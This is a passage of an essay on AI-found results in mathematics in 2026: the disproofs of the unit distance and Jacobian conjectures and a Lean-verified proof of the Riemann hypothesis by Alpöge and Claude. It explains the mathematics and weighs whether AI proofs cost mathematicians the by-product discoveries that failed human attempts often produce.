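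Open conjectures differ from these test problems because people have usually tried the common methods already. If only an unusual method works, a model that tries few methods will find the proof later or not at all, but any proof it finds will use the unusual method. Training also doesn't always leave a model with few ideas. For example, the reasoning behind the 2026 result on the unit distance problem, a question about points in the plane, covered a wide range of ideas.

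Most of the methods in these experiments are also in textbooks, so mathematicians would still have coordinates, for example, if a model stopped using them to solve geometry problems. Even the 50 strategies missing from Yang and colleagues' human collection are new ways to solve competition problems, which are far from new theories. To measure the loss of by-products, researchers would have to start from unproved statements, obtain several different proofs of each, and follow what mathematicians did with the proofs.

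## Two AI counterexamples of 2026: the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures

Nobody has run that study, but two conjectures that AI systems disproved in 2026 offer some of the same evidence. A model at OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July. In both cases, people soon found other ways to reach the same or closely related results, and mathematicians had several months to build on them.

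### Equal distances among points in the plane

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of n points has n − 1 such pairs and a square grid has about 2n. Erdős got more from the grid by choosing a different unit. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², each point in the middle of a large grid has 16 others at distance √65, eight for each sum. Shrinking the grid so that √65 becomes 1 gives nearly 8n unit distances. Replacing 65 = 5 × 13 with 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 gives each of these points 32 such neighbours, and each new prime factor that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number again. But the distance grows too, so the grid has to be much larger before most points have all their neighbours. At best this gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant.

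Because log log n grows without limit, though very slowly, that exponent falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better and that the largest possible number is n^(1+o(1)), meaning that for any ε above zero, every large enough set of n points has fewer than n^(1+ε) unit distances. The best upper bound, a constant times n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

Nobody improved on the grid in 80 years, which encouraged people to believe the conjecture. Another reason, which Morrison mentions in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, was that in 2025 Alon, Bucić and Sauermann had proved a bound of this kind for most other ways of measuring distance.

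### Many steps from one prime

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the unit distance conjecture during a test on a collection of Erdős's problems. Nine mathematicians checked the proof, shortened it and added their own reflections in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

The proof generalises Erdős's grid. The grid's points correspond to the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Here 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1, so adding it to a point moves the point by one unit. Other primes that split give other steps of length 1, but each splits into only two factors, so Erdős needed larger and larger primes to get more steps.

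The model replaced the Gaussian integers with the integers of larger number fields. A number field consists of all the numbers one can build from fractions and a root of a polynomial, and its degree is the number of independent fractions needed to describe one of its members (two for a + bi). In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors. A number in this field also has f positions in the plane, one for each mirror-image pair of the polynomial's roots, because any root can replace the chosen one. The shortened proof has four steps.

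1. For each of the f pairs, distribute k factors between its two members, which one can do in k + 1 ways. This gives (k + 1)^f combinations. The factors are ideal numbers like Kummer's, so a combination need not be an actual number. But the combinations fall into at most h classes, where h depends on the field, and comparing two from the same class does produce an actual number. The largest class yields at least (k + 1)^f / h different steps of length 1.
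2. Choose fields in which h is at most r^(2f) for a fixed r. There are then at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f steps, and a large k makes the number in brackets as big as necessary.
3. Collect all numbers in the field that have a certain fixed denominator and whose f positions all lie in a disc of fixed size. There are at most A^f of them for some constant A. Each step has length 1 in every position, so enough of the points stay inside the discs when one adds it.
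4. Keep one position of each number, which gives n points in the plane. After all losses, they have on average at least B^f neighbours at distance 1, where B is a constant above 1.

Since n is at most A^f, the number of unit distances is at least

½ n B^f ≥ ½ n^(1 + log B / log A).

A and B stay the same as f grows, so the exponent stays above 1 and the conjecture is false. If A were 1,000 and B were 2, the exponent would be 1.1. The real constants give an exponent much closer to 1. In the example Alon and colleagues work out, k has 18 digits and the exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

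The proof also needs infinitely many fields in which r stays fixed while the degree grows, and number theorists had already constructed such fields. Golod and Shafarevich published the basic construction in 1964, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna later built versions in which infinitely many primes split completely. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, says that Erdős fixed the field and varied the primes, while the new proof fixes the primes and varies the field. The AI proof used several primes and a delicate balance between them, but Will Sawin, another of the nine, noticed after reading it that one prime was enough.

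### Why experts had not looked

According to Thomas Bloom, for a human to have found the counterexample, a good mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove the conjecture although Erdős believed it, persist with other number fields, and know enough class field theory to recognise that suitable fields exist. Bloom thinks that most human effort probably went into trying to prove the conjecture, even though Erdős's $500 prize also covered a disproof.

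Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the unit distance problem, but it never occurred to him to look for a counterexample. The conjecture would have implied the result on distinct distances that Guth and Katz later proved by other means, so he expected someone to prove the conjecture eventually too. Daniel Litt suggests that experts may have fixed on a wrong belief or not known the field that held the answer. If so, Litt writes, specialisation has "cost us some high-quality science".

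Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample, so habit was not the only obstacle. He tried number fields of bounded degree and thought of letting the degree grow, but found the idea daunting because such arguments are hard to control and often fail. Sawin explains that early attempts would have been discouraging because generalising Erdős's grid to any fixed field of the right type gives Erdős's bound again, with no sign that the choice of field matters. The goal was deceptive in Lehman and Stanley's sense, since anyone who judged progress by the size of the bound would have seen none.

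Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the nine authors' expertise could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the AI's. But without the AI proof, they would have had no particular reason to form such a group or to look. She is judging with hindsight, and Tsimerman warns that finished proofs always look more obvious than they were. If Wood is right, though, habit kept mathematicians from trying an approach that an AI system then used, at least six decades after the first of the approach's ingredients appeared. In this case people had neglected the approach that worked, whereas the argument that AI proofs prevent discoveries often assumes that people would have explored the neglected approaches.

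Shankar read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works towards an answer. In most of it, the model searches for a counterexample. It moves quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then reaches the crucial idea and develops it methodically. OpenAI published an abridged version, so others can examine some of the abandoned attempts.

Bloom also gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof has taught us something new. Number theory has much more to offer discrete geometry than people suspected, but the construction introduces no powerful geometric tools or unexpected structural results of the kind that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. This is the best evidence in this case that a by-product is missing. It does not show that the AI proof caused a loss, because the conjecture is false and no correct proof of it could have supplied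 those tools. People might have found some of them in failed attempts, just as Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem produced useful methods, and they can still look for them while trying to lower the 4/3 bound.

### Counting the hints

Gowers uses the disproof to ask how one could measure the difficulty of finding a proof. Suppose an expert receives a sequence of k zeros and ones that encodes hints, with short codes for hints that are useful in many problems. An expert without the hints could try all 2^k sequences. Gowers therefore suggests a measure of roughly

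2^k + t,

where t is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof with the hints. He admits that the measure needs refinement, for example because some hints are short but very surprising.

The first hint for the unit distance problem would be to look for a counterexample. This hint is only one bit long, since the only alternative is to look for a proof. A second, equally general hint would lead the expert from Erdős's grid to other number fields. Sawin proposed a third hint, to try fields of increasing degree but with primes of bounded size. Gowers concludes that the whole sequence of hints is probably short. He guesses that Guth and Katz's proof would need a much longer sequence, because the proof contains several ideas with no obvious connection to the problem.

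The formula supports the premise that a goal-directed search takes the route that needs the fewest bits of hints. If one route needs 10 bits and another needs 30, the first has about a thousand sequences to try and the second about a billion. A search that starts with short sequences will almost always find the first route and stop. The second route contains more surprises, so one would expect it to contain more new concepts. But the number of bits depends on what experts already know. The fields of growing degree needed few bits because others had already built them for different purposes, so a new theory reduces the number of bits that some later routes need. A short route can also be fruitful, as Dvir's proof was.

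Beliefs also affect how much effort a search takes. Gowers says the first hint was worth more than one bit because hardly anyone expected the conjecture to be false. Suppose experts gave a counterexample a 5% chance and divided their effort accordingly. The hint would then be worth log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits, compared with one bit for a searcher that divides its effort equally between proof and disproof. People who share a mistaken belief can therefore need ten times as much effort to find the same route, which may partly explain why the AI system found it first.

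### From distances to sums and products

Improvements came within days. Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) raised the exponent to 1.014 by choosing fields in which many small primes split. The online list *Erdős unit distance exponent* records further gains by people who posted on mathematics forums, several of whom worked with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. By about 25 May, Naslund had reached 1.0358. Sawin also showed that this method can't get past about 1.243, so even its best possible result would leave a gap below 4/3.

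Interest in the upper bound rose too. A week after the announcement, Senger (2026) released an unfinished argument, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, citing the "upsurge in interest" as the reason. At least in the short run, this is the opposite of what the fourth premise predicts.

A second AI proof, which Anthropic published as *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, instead takes its steps from fields in which the equation a² + b² = 4 has infinitely many solutions among the field's own integers. Halving each solution gives a step of length 1. As written, the proof shows only that the number of unit distances can exceed n^(1 + C/log log n) for every constant C. This refutes the sharper form of Erdős's conjecture, but the exponent still tends to 1, so the two proofs also differ in what they establish.

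The most important by-product so far is a disproof of the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. If a member can be paired with itself, the set {1, 2, 3, 4} has seven different sums of two members and nine different products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has ten sums and seven products. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that a large set A can't have few of both, and that the larger count is always at least |A|^(2−o(1)), where |A| is the number of members. Before the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, constructed sets of real numbers for which both counts are at most |A|^(2−c), with a fixed c above zero.

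They again used number fields of growing degree. They took a box P of integers in such a field and multiplied them by a set G of units, which are integers whose reciprocals are also integers, such as 1 + √2. Multiplying two units gives another unit, so many of the products coincide, while the box keeps the number of sums low. The constant c is tiny (they show it is at least 0.00000087), but any fixed positive value is enough.

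Bloom and colleagues say that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to try this, and that people produced almost all of the proof, with GPT-5.5 Pro contributing one short lemma. They also found counterexamples in several other number systems and showed that part of a known upper bound on the number of solutions of certain equations is best possible. The original question about whole numbers is still open. *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (October 2026) shows that constructions of this type obey the conjecture within one fixed field, so the growing degree is essential here too.

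Sawin examined two related problems where the method does not work, the smallest number of distinct distances and the number of unit distances in three-dimensional space. For distinct distances, a prime of size p would improve the bound by a factor of only about 1 + 1/p for each copy of it in the field, which is far too little to offset the losses. The three-dimensional problem has a similar obstacle.

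### Eight attempts at the same conjecture

The sum-product conjecture also provided a small test of whether repeated searches find different routes. Yichen Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, gave the model the same task eight times: propose a plan, write a proof and review it. The model had no web access, and its version dates from 23 April, before either disproof was public, so it could not have copied them. It succeeded in seven runs and in the other reported a gap it could not close.

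Five of the seven proofs multiply units by other integers, as Bloom and colleagues do. The other two use no units. They take all the integers in a field whose positions y₁, …, y_d satisfy

|y₁|^p + |y₂|^p + … + |y_d|^p ≤ T^p d

for a small p and a fixed T, and show that this region behaves well under both addition and multiplication. These proofs need less number theory but a harder count. If two of the seven proofs are chosen at random, the chance that they belong to different groups is 10 in 21, or 48%. Someone who had stopped at the first correct proof would have had about a 29% chance of getting one without units.

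This is more variety than one might expect from the training experiments, although seven proofs are a small sample. But all seven begin with number fields of growing degree, as do the three other proofs that Huang compared with them. The eight runs therefore produced different ways to finish the proof from the same starting point. The prompt also stated that the conjecture was false, which is Gowers's first hint. Huang estimates that without it one would have to attempt both a proof and a disproof, which would take about twice the work, as expected for a one-bit hint.

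### A map that sends three points to one

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn n complex numbers into n others by polynomial formulas. An example is the map from (x, y) to (x, y + x²), which one can undo by subtracting x² from the second coordinate. The Jacobian determinant, calculated from the map's derivatives, measures how the map stretches volume near a point. If it isn't zero, nearby points go to different places, so the map is invertible close to that point. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, the whole map has a polynomial inverse. The restriction to polynomials is essential. For example, the function e^z has a derivative that is never zero, yet it takes the same value at 0 and 2πi.

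The question had been open since 1939. On 19 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables, which Claude Fable had helped to find. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. The map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

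(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with school algebra, though the calculation is long. Nothing in the formulas explains why the map works, and finding them by trial and error looks hopeless, because the determinant could have had about 1,300 nonconstant terms and all of them cancel.

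### Tao's digestion

Tao's explanation, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, posted on 21 July 2026, starts by multiplying a linear polynomial L = az + bw by a quadratic one, Q = cz² + dzw + ew², to get a cubic. The map sends the pair (L, Q) to this cubic, and z and w are only the polynomials' variables, not coordinates of the map. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, any of which can serve as L, so three different pairs give the same cubic and the map is three-to-one. But if L and Q have no common root, a small change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly, and it is still clear which root belongs to L. The map is therefore invertible close to each such pair.

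The pairs have five coefficients, and the counterexample needs three variables. Tao imposes two conditions:

a²e − abd + cb² = 1 and ad + bc = 1.

The first condition ensures that L and Q share no roots and fixes how they are scaled. The second makes the coefficient of z²w in the cubic equal to 1, so only the other three coefficients can vary. The pairs L and Q that meet both conditions form a three-dimensional set, and a polynomial change of coordinates turns this set into ordinary three-dimensional space. In these coordinates, the multiplication map is the counterexample.

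The three colliding points are now easy to understand. Their common image corresponds to the cubic

z²w − w³/4 = w(z − w/2)(z + w/2),

and each point corresponds to choosing a different factor as L, up to a constant. Tao still describes one step as a miracle. There are three types of second condition, and the solutions form ordinary space only for the type used here. He can verify this by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it.

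Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, objects that this digestion is also a report of AI-generated thoughts, which leaves people as messengers between machines. Tao says only that he used a chatbot to discuss aspects of the problem and confirm several calculations. Weinreich argues more generally that people understand an argument best when they write it up themselves. This could matter for by-products, since someone who has only read an explanation may be less likely to see where else the argument applies.

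### What followed the counterexample

Other explanations came quickly. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, recounts that Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July and that Speyer gave a geometric explanation three days later. In Speyer's explanation, the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. Such a sweep can reach the same point several times, much as a point outside a circle lies on two of its tangents. Gao generalised this to every dimension above two, with maps that send as many points as one likes to a typical target. Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing, but Gao says the main idea was human.

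Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the Jacobian conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how someone could have found a counterexample without AI. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, which van den Essen published in September 2026, shows how to do so with very elementary mathematics. Like Wood's judgement about unit distances, this suggests that mathematicians could have found the result themselves.

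The counterexample also led to the disproof of other conjectures. In 2017 Derksen, van den Essen and Zhao had shown that the Gaussian Moments Conjecture, a statement about averages of powers of polynomials in normally distributed variables, would imply the Jacobian conjecture, so it had to be false too. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) describes how ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro, when told of the disproof, produced a counterexample with four variables, which Claude Fable 5 then used to find one with three. Further exploration with ChatGPT led to *Counterexamples to the xz-Conjecture and the Mathieu Conjecture for SU(2)* (2026), which refutes a similar statement about averages over a group closely related to rotations. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) discusses another related conjecture and cites a five-variable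 counterexample to yet another, the Hessian conjecture.

Weinreich counts tens of follow-up papers within a week, many written with AI, and fears they will form a literature that nobody has properly understood. The number of papers is poor evidence of discovery, and several of these results follow approaches that people had already outlined. Gao's construction is a better candidate for a new method, but nobody yet knows whether it is useful outside this problem.

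The two-variable case is still open. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (November 2026) describes mathematicians as "fixated" on it and says that neither people nor AI systems have found a proof or a counterexample.

### How the two cases compare

The unit distance disproof came with a method and a partial record of how the model found it. The Jacobian counterexample came only as formulas, and van den Essen writes that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found it. The missing record delayed understanding only briefly, because Speyer's explanation took just four days, but it may contain ideas that would help with the two-variable case.

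The two counterexamples differ more in their by-products. The unit distance proof brought a technique into a subject where few people had used it, and Bloom and colleagues applied the technique to a problem that AI had not yet settled. The by-products of the Jacobian counterexample mostly followed from earlier proofs that one conjecture implied another. In both cases AI led to at least some discoveries sooner, and there is no clear example of a by-product that it has delayed.

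Both subjects also still have a famous open question, the true exponent for unit distances and the two-variable case for the Jacobian conjecture. After Thurston's work on foliations, there were few such questions and people left the field. But they took a couple of years to leave, and only about six months have passed since the unit distance counterexample and four since the Jacobian one, so an active autumn doesn't rule out a later exodus.

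Both conjectures were false, so neither case can show what happens when an AI proof replaces a richer proof of the same theorem. They do raise the question of whether failed attempts at a proof lead to other discoveries. In 1982 Bass, Connell and Wright showed that proving the Jacobian conjecture for polynomials of degree three would be enough to prove it in every dimension. If Alpöge's map had been known since 1940, mathematicians would have had much less reason to work on this reduction, which adds variables and so does not help with the two-variable case. An early counterexample might therefore have prevented some of the theory built around the conjecture, though it would also have spared mathematicians decades of trying to prove something false.

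## The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Unlike the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, the Riemann hypothesis is true, and many mathematicians expected a proof to require new mathematics. The proof that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude produced in November 2026 is therefore a harder test of whether goal-directed search skips something valuable, although mathematicians have had only two weeks to study it.

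### The primes and the zeros

Near a large number t, roughly one number in log t is prime. Adding up 1/log t for every whole number from 2 to a million predicts about 78,627 primes, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that the error in this prediction never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 here.

Bernhard Riemann's original version concerns the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex values of s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the error in the estimated number of primes, and its real part determines how fast the wave grows. The generalized hypothesis is the same statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which help count the primes that leave a given remainder when divided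 by a given number, such as those that leave 1 when divided by 4.

Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". The proof turned the conclusions of these results into theorems, as any other proof would have.

But the open question also led to other discoveries. In 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test for whether a number is prime, but it was guaranteed to work only if the generalized hypothesis was true. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a fast test that needed no unproved assumption. If someone had proved the generalized hypothesis in 1976, mathematicians would have known at once that Miller's test was both fast and certain, and the 2002 test might have been found much later. The delay would have made little practical difference,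 since programmers mostly use other tests, but mathematics would have lacked an attractive idea for a while.

### What people expected a proof to need

In March 2026, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked Tao whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis might contain surprisingly little insight. Tao replied that nobody knew, and that some theorems, perhaps including the four-colour theorem, may have no elegant proof. He thought the Riemann hypothesis was different, and said mathematicians were "pretty sure" that proving it would take a new type of mathematics or a connection between two previously unconnected areas.

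In October, Tao still thought the problem needed something more than current AI systems, and he predicted on a podcast that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050 (Zador, *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*). Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution in 2035, and as recently as July had expected one in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026) cautions in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that many of them don't update their forecasts.

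These dates show roughly how much work the AI proof cut short. If the hypothesis would otherwise have stayed open until 2035, mathematicians lost nine years in which attempts to prove it might have led to other discoveries. They had already had 167 years to make discoveries this way.

Two research programmes had pursued the hypothesis by quite different routes. One, usually credited to David Hilbert and George Pólya, writes each zero as ½ + it and looks for an operator whose spectrum consists of the numbers t. A small matrix shows why this would help. If its rows are (a, b) and (b, d), its eigenvalues are the solutions of

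t² − (a + d)t + ad − b² = 0.

The discriminant of this equation is (a − d)² + 4b², which is never negative, so the eigenvalues are real. Self-adjoint operators are the infinite-dimensional counterpart of symmetric matrices, and their spectra are real too. If the numbers t are real, every zero has real part ½. This programme has already led to much other research. In the 1970s Hugh Montgomery and the physicist Freeman Dyson noticed that the spacings between the zeros resemble those between the eigenvalues of large random matrices, and mathematicians have studied the connection ever since.

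The other programme is an attempt to copy Weil's proof for curves over finite fields. That proof uses a surface made of pairs of points on the curve. The whole numbers behave in many ways like a curve, but they have no underlying field over which to form the pairs. Some mathematicians have therefore tried to make sense of a "field with one element", even though an ordinary field has at least two, 0 and 1.

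### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Alpöge and Claude took a third route, starting from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for the finite-field analogue. The method resembles Dvir's argument about Kakeya sets. To show that an equation has few solutions, one builds a nonzero polynomial of degree D that has every solution as a root repeated at least m times. The polynomial has at most D roots, counted with repetition, so the equation has at most D/m solutions.

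The method gets its strength from this repetition, called multiplicity, which derivatives detect. For example, (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at 2, because the polynomial and its first two derivatives are all zero there. Whole numbers are constants and have no useful derivatives, so Alpöge describes multiplicity as hard to find over the integers.

According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with an OpenAI announcement about a version of Stepanov's method and ends with the generalized hypothesis on 16 November. Alpöge recalls recognising an argument in OpenAI's work as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. He first combined two quite different ideas in a simpler model problem, then looked for a setting where the same tricks would work for the primes.

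He chose a setting that involves automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions such as the modular forms in Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. A theta lift turns one automorphic form into another with a different group of symmetries. In the new proof, each lift has the same effect as one more unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and admits that he has little mastery of the automorphic forms this part depends on.

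On 20 November Alpöge released a short statement and about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres also summarises a *Quanta Magazine* article in which Konstantin Kakaes contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore weaker evidence than those results of what a machine does with a conjecture when it works without guidance. It does show one goal-directed search supplying an idea to another, since Alpöge built on an argument that OpenAI had published for a different purpose.

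Since his student days, Alpöge had planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis decades later, and he tried to learn every tool that might help. A famous open problem can give a young mathematician a reason to study widely, but the Riemann hypothesis no longer does because it has been proved.

### Certifying 17 million lines

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the whole argument. Two of these checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a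 false argument.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker finished its check in under 28 minutes. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the same checker accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten version in two editions, a readable one of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original and has 794 files instead of 175,187. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that it proves the same five theorems. Most of the original length was evidently unnecessary, but the rewritten version takes the same approach, so it is closer to shortening the chessboard enumeration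 than to finding the colouring.

### How the argument works

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the proof into a hard estimate about primes and two better-understood steps that turn it into the hypothesis. The estimate concerns sums such as

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where n runs over the whole numbers up to y, γ is about 0.577, and Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and zero otherwise. The last two terms cancel the growth that one would expect from the average frequency of primes, so G(y) measures how far the primes depart from it.

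For y = 10, the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute 9.11, and the other terms contribute −7.25. This makes G(10) about 1.86, close to the constant log 2π, which is about 1.84. Under the Riemann hypothesis, the gap between G(y) and this constant is never more than about 0.046√y. At y = 10 this bound is about 0.15, and the actual gap is about 0.02.

Each zero ρ outside −2, −4, −6, … contributes a wave to G(y),

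−y^ρ / (ρ(ρ − 1)),

whose height grows like y to the power of the real part of ρ. The proof combines sums of this kind with positive weights, so that a zero's contributions can't cancel. It then shows that the combined sum is at most x^(1/2 + 9ε) at every point x of certain windows, where ε can be as small as one likes. The windows run from Y to Y^(3/2), for instance from a million to a billion, and Y can be arbitrarily large.

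A zero with real part 0.6 would contradict this bound. Its wave would keep rising to heights of about x^0.6, so it would exceed the bound somewhere in a window this long once Y is large and ε is below 0.01. An upper bound is enough because the wave oscillates, so it must rise as well as fall. The full argument uses an integral transform and high derivatives to isolate one zero's wave from the others. It rules out all zeros to the right of the line with real part ½. Since 1 − ρ is a nontrivial zero of ζ whenever ρ is, there are no nontrivial zeros to the left either.

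The bound itself comes from the chain of theta lifts, together with Galois representations, which encode the symmetries of the roots of polynomials, and estimates from Iwasawa theory, a branch of number theory. Proving this bound is the difficult part of the argument. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems, explains the proof for ζ in the style of classical number theory. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further statements without proving any of them outright. A specialist can therefore follow the last part of the argument on paper, but still has to rely on Lean for much of the proof that the primes obey the bound.

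### A map of five proofs

Several experts noticed how much existing mathematics the proof uses. Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, on the day of the release, that the proof appeared to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, which links number theory and automorphic forms. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

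Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, tried to measure this breadth with Claude's help. He divided mathematics into 35 fields by grouping about 30,000 highly cited papers by title and topic. Software then assigned each file of a Lean proof to one field, using the file's name and the names of the results in it. Every definition, lemma or theorem in the file counts as a step in that field, and two steps are linked if one uses the other.

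Zador compared the Riemann proof with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and three proofs by people: Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, Lennart Carleson's 1966 proof of his theorem on Fourier series, and the 2023 proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in additive combinatorics. The Riemann proof ranked first on both of his measures. It covered 12 fields, and 29% of its links joined two different fields.

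The figure of 12 is an effective number of fields. A proof with its steps spread evenly over N fields scores N, while one with 98% of its steps in one field and 1% in each of two others scores barely more than 1. In the Riemann proof, 29% of the links between steps join different fields, compared with about 92% if the steps were spread evenly over 12 fields and used one another at random. Most steps therefore build on others in the same field.

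Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that the classification is automatic. Classification errors would tend to make a proof look broader than it is. If the software mislabelled one file in ten at random, nearly a fifth of the links between different files in the same field would appear to join two fields. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, which maps the same code, uses a different classifier that agrees with a language model's reading only about half the time. Zador also assigned fields more roughly for Fermat's last theorem and Navier–Stokes than for the other three.

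The comparison also depends on how people write Lean. A project has to prove any background that Mathlib lacks, so a theorem whose background was already in Mathlib may look narrower than it is. The 76,000-line version contains the same argument, so running the same analysis on it would be a useful check. A large change in the scores would mean that they depend heavily on how the code is organised.

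Even a perfect map would not show whether the proof contains a new theory. The software has to assign every step to one of 35 existing fields, so it cannot identify a new one. It would probably have classified Kummer's ideal numbers as ordinary number theory, although they changed that field. A proof can also use standard results from a dozen fields without adding a concept to any of them.

Zador writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can tell so far. That would contradict only half of what Tao said in March, because he also mentioned a new connection between separate areas. Using theta lifts in place of multiplicity looks like such a connection, at least as Alpöge describes it. A different approach to the proof may lead to the new theory that others hoped for, or that theory may never have been necessary.

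### Whether anyone knows why it is true

Brian Conrad, a number theorist, called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theorist's blog, quotes this remark and disagrees, asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. Persiflage borrows an image from Daniel Litt, in which Alpöge has found a book containing a proof and taken it off the shelf, and now everyone can try to read it. (A later note concedes that this wording makes Alpöge sound too passive.)

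So far the book has not explained much. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, who wrote the four criteria that the Lean community applied, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Zador reports that many mathematicians call proofs of this kind sterile. According to McBurnett, Alpöge himself thinks the right concepts are still missing and regards any real difficulty as a sign of a poor set-up. If nobody finds those concepts, a machine will have settled the hypothesis without explaining why it is true, which is what people most wanted from the answer.

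It is far too early to conclude that. Tao ranked the proof as the least digested of three results announced on the same day. The general strategy of the second, on the Navier–Stokes equations, was already clear and followed a path experts had expected. Persiflage writes that "now the work on RH can begin", and Scott Aaronson, whom Torres also cites, thinks extracting the ideas of the Riemann proof will take years.

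That work has started quickly. By 30 November, McBurnett had listed a 45-page outline of the shortened proof by Rubinstein and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola and Claude that states which steps it assumes without proof. The company Axiom had extended the method to the corresponding hypothesis for whole families of number fields, though its result assumes three published theorems. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

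Tao had described much of this in March. In the interview with Patel, he argued that Lean makes it easy to study each lemma on its own and spot the unfamiliar ones, and that mathematicians might one day make a profession of removing parts of huge proofs to find more elegant versions. The subject also has two advantages that foliations lacked after Thurston. Famous neighbouring problems remain, such as whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, and Alpöge has said he intends to explain the proof and write it up properly.

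The amount of work going into digesting the proof is evidence against a rapid loss of interest. But nearly all of this work concerns Alpöge and Claude's approach, and it may well produce a short and enlightening version of their argument without bringing anyone closer to an operator or a field with one element.

### Other routes since November

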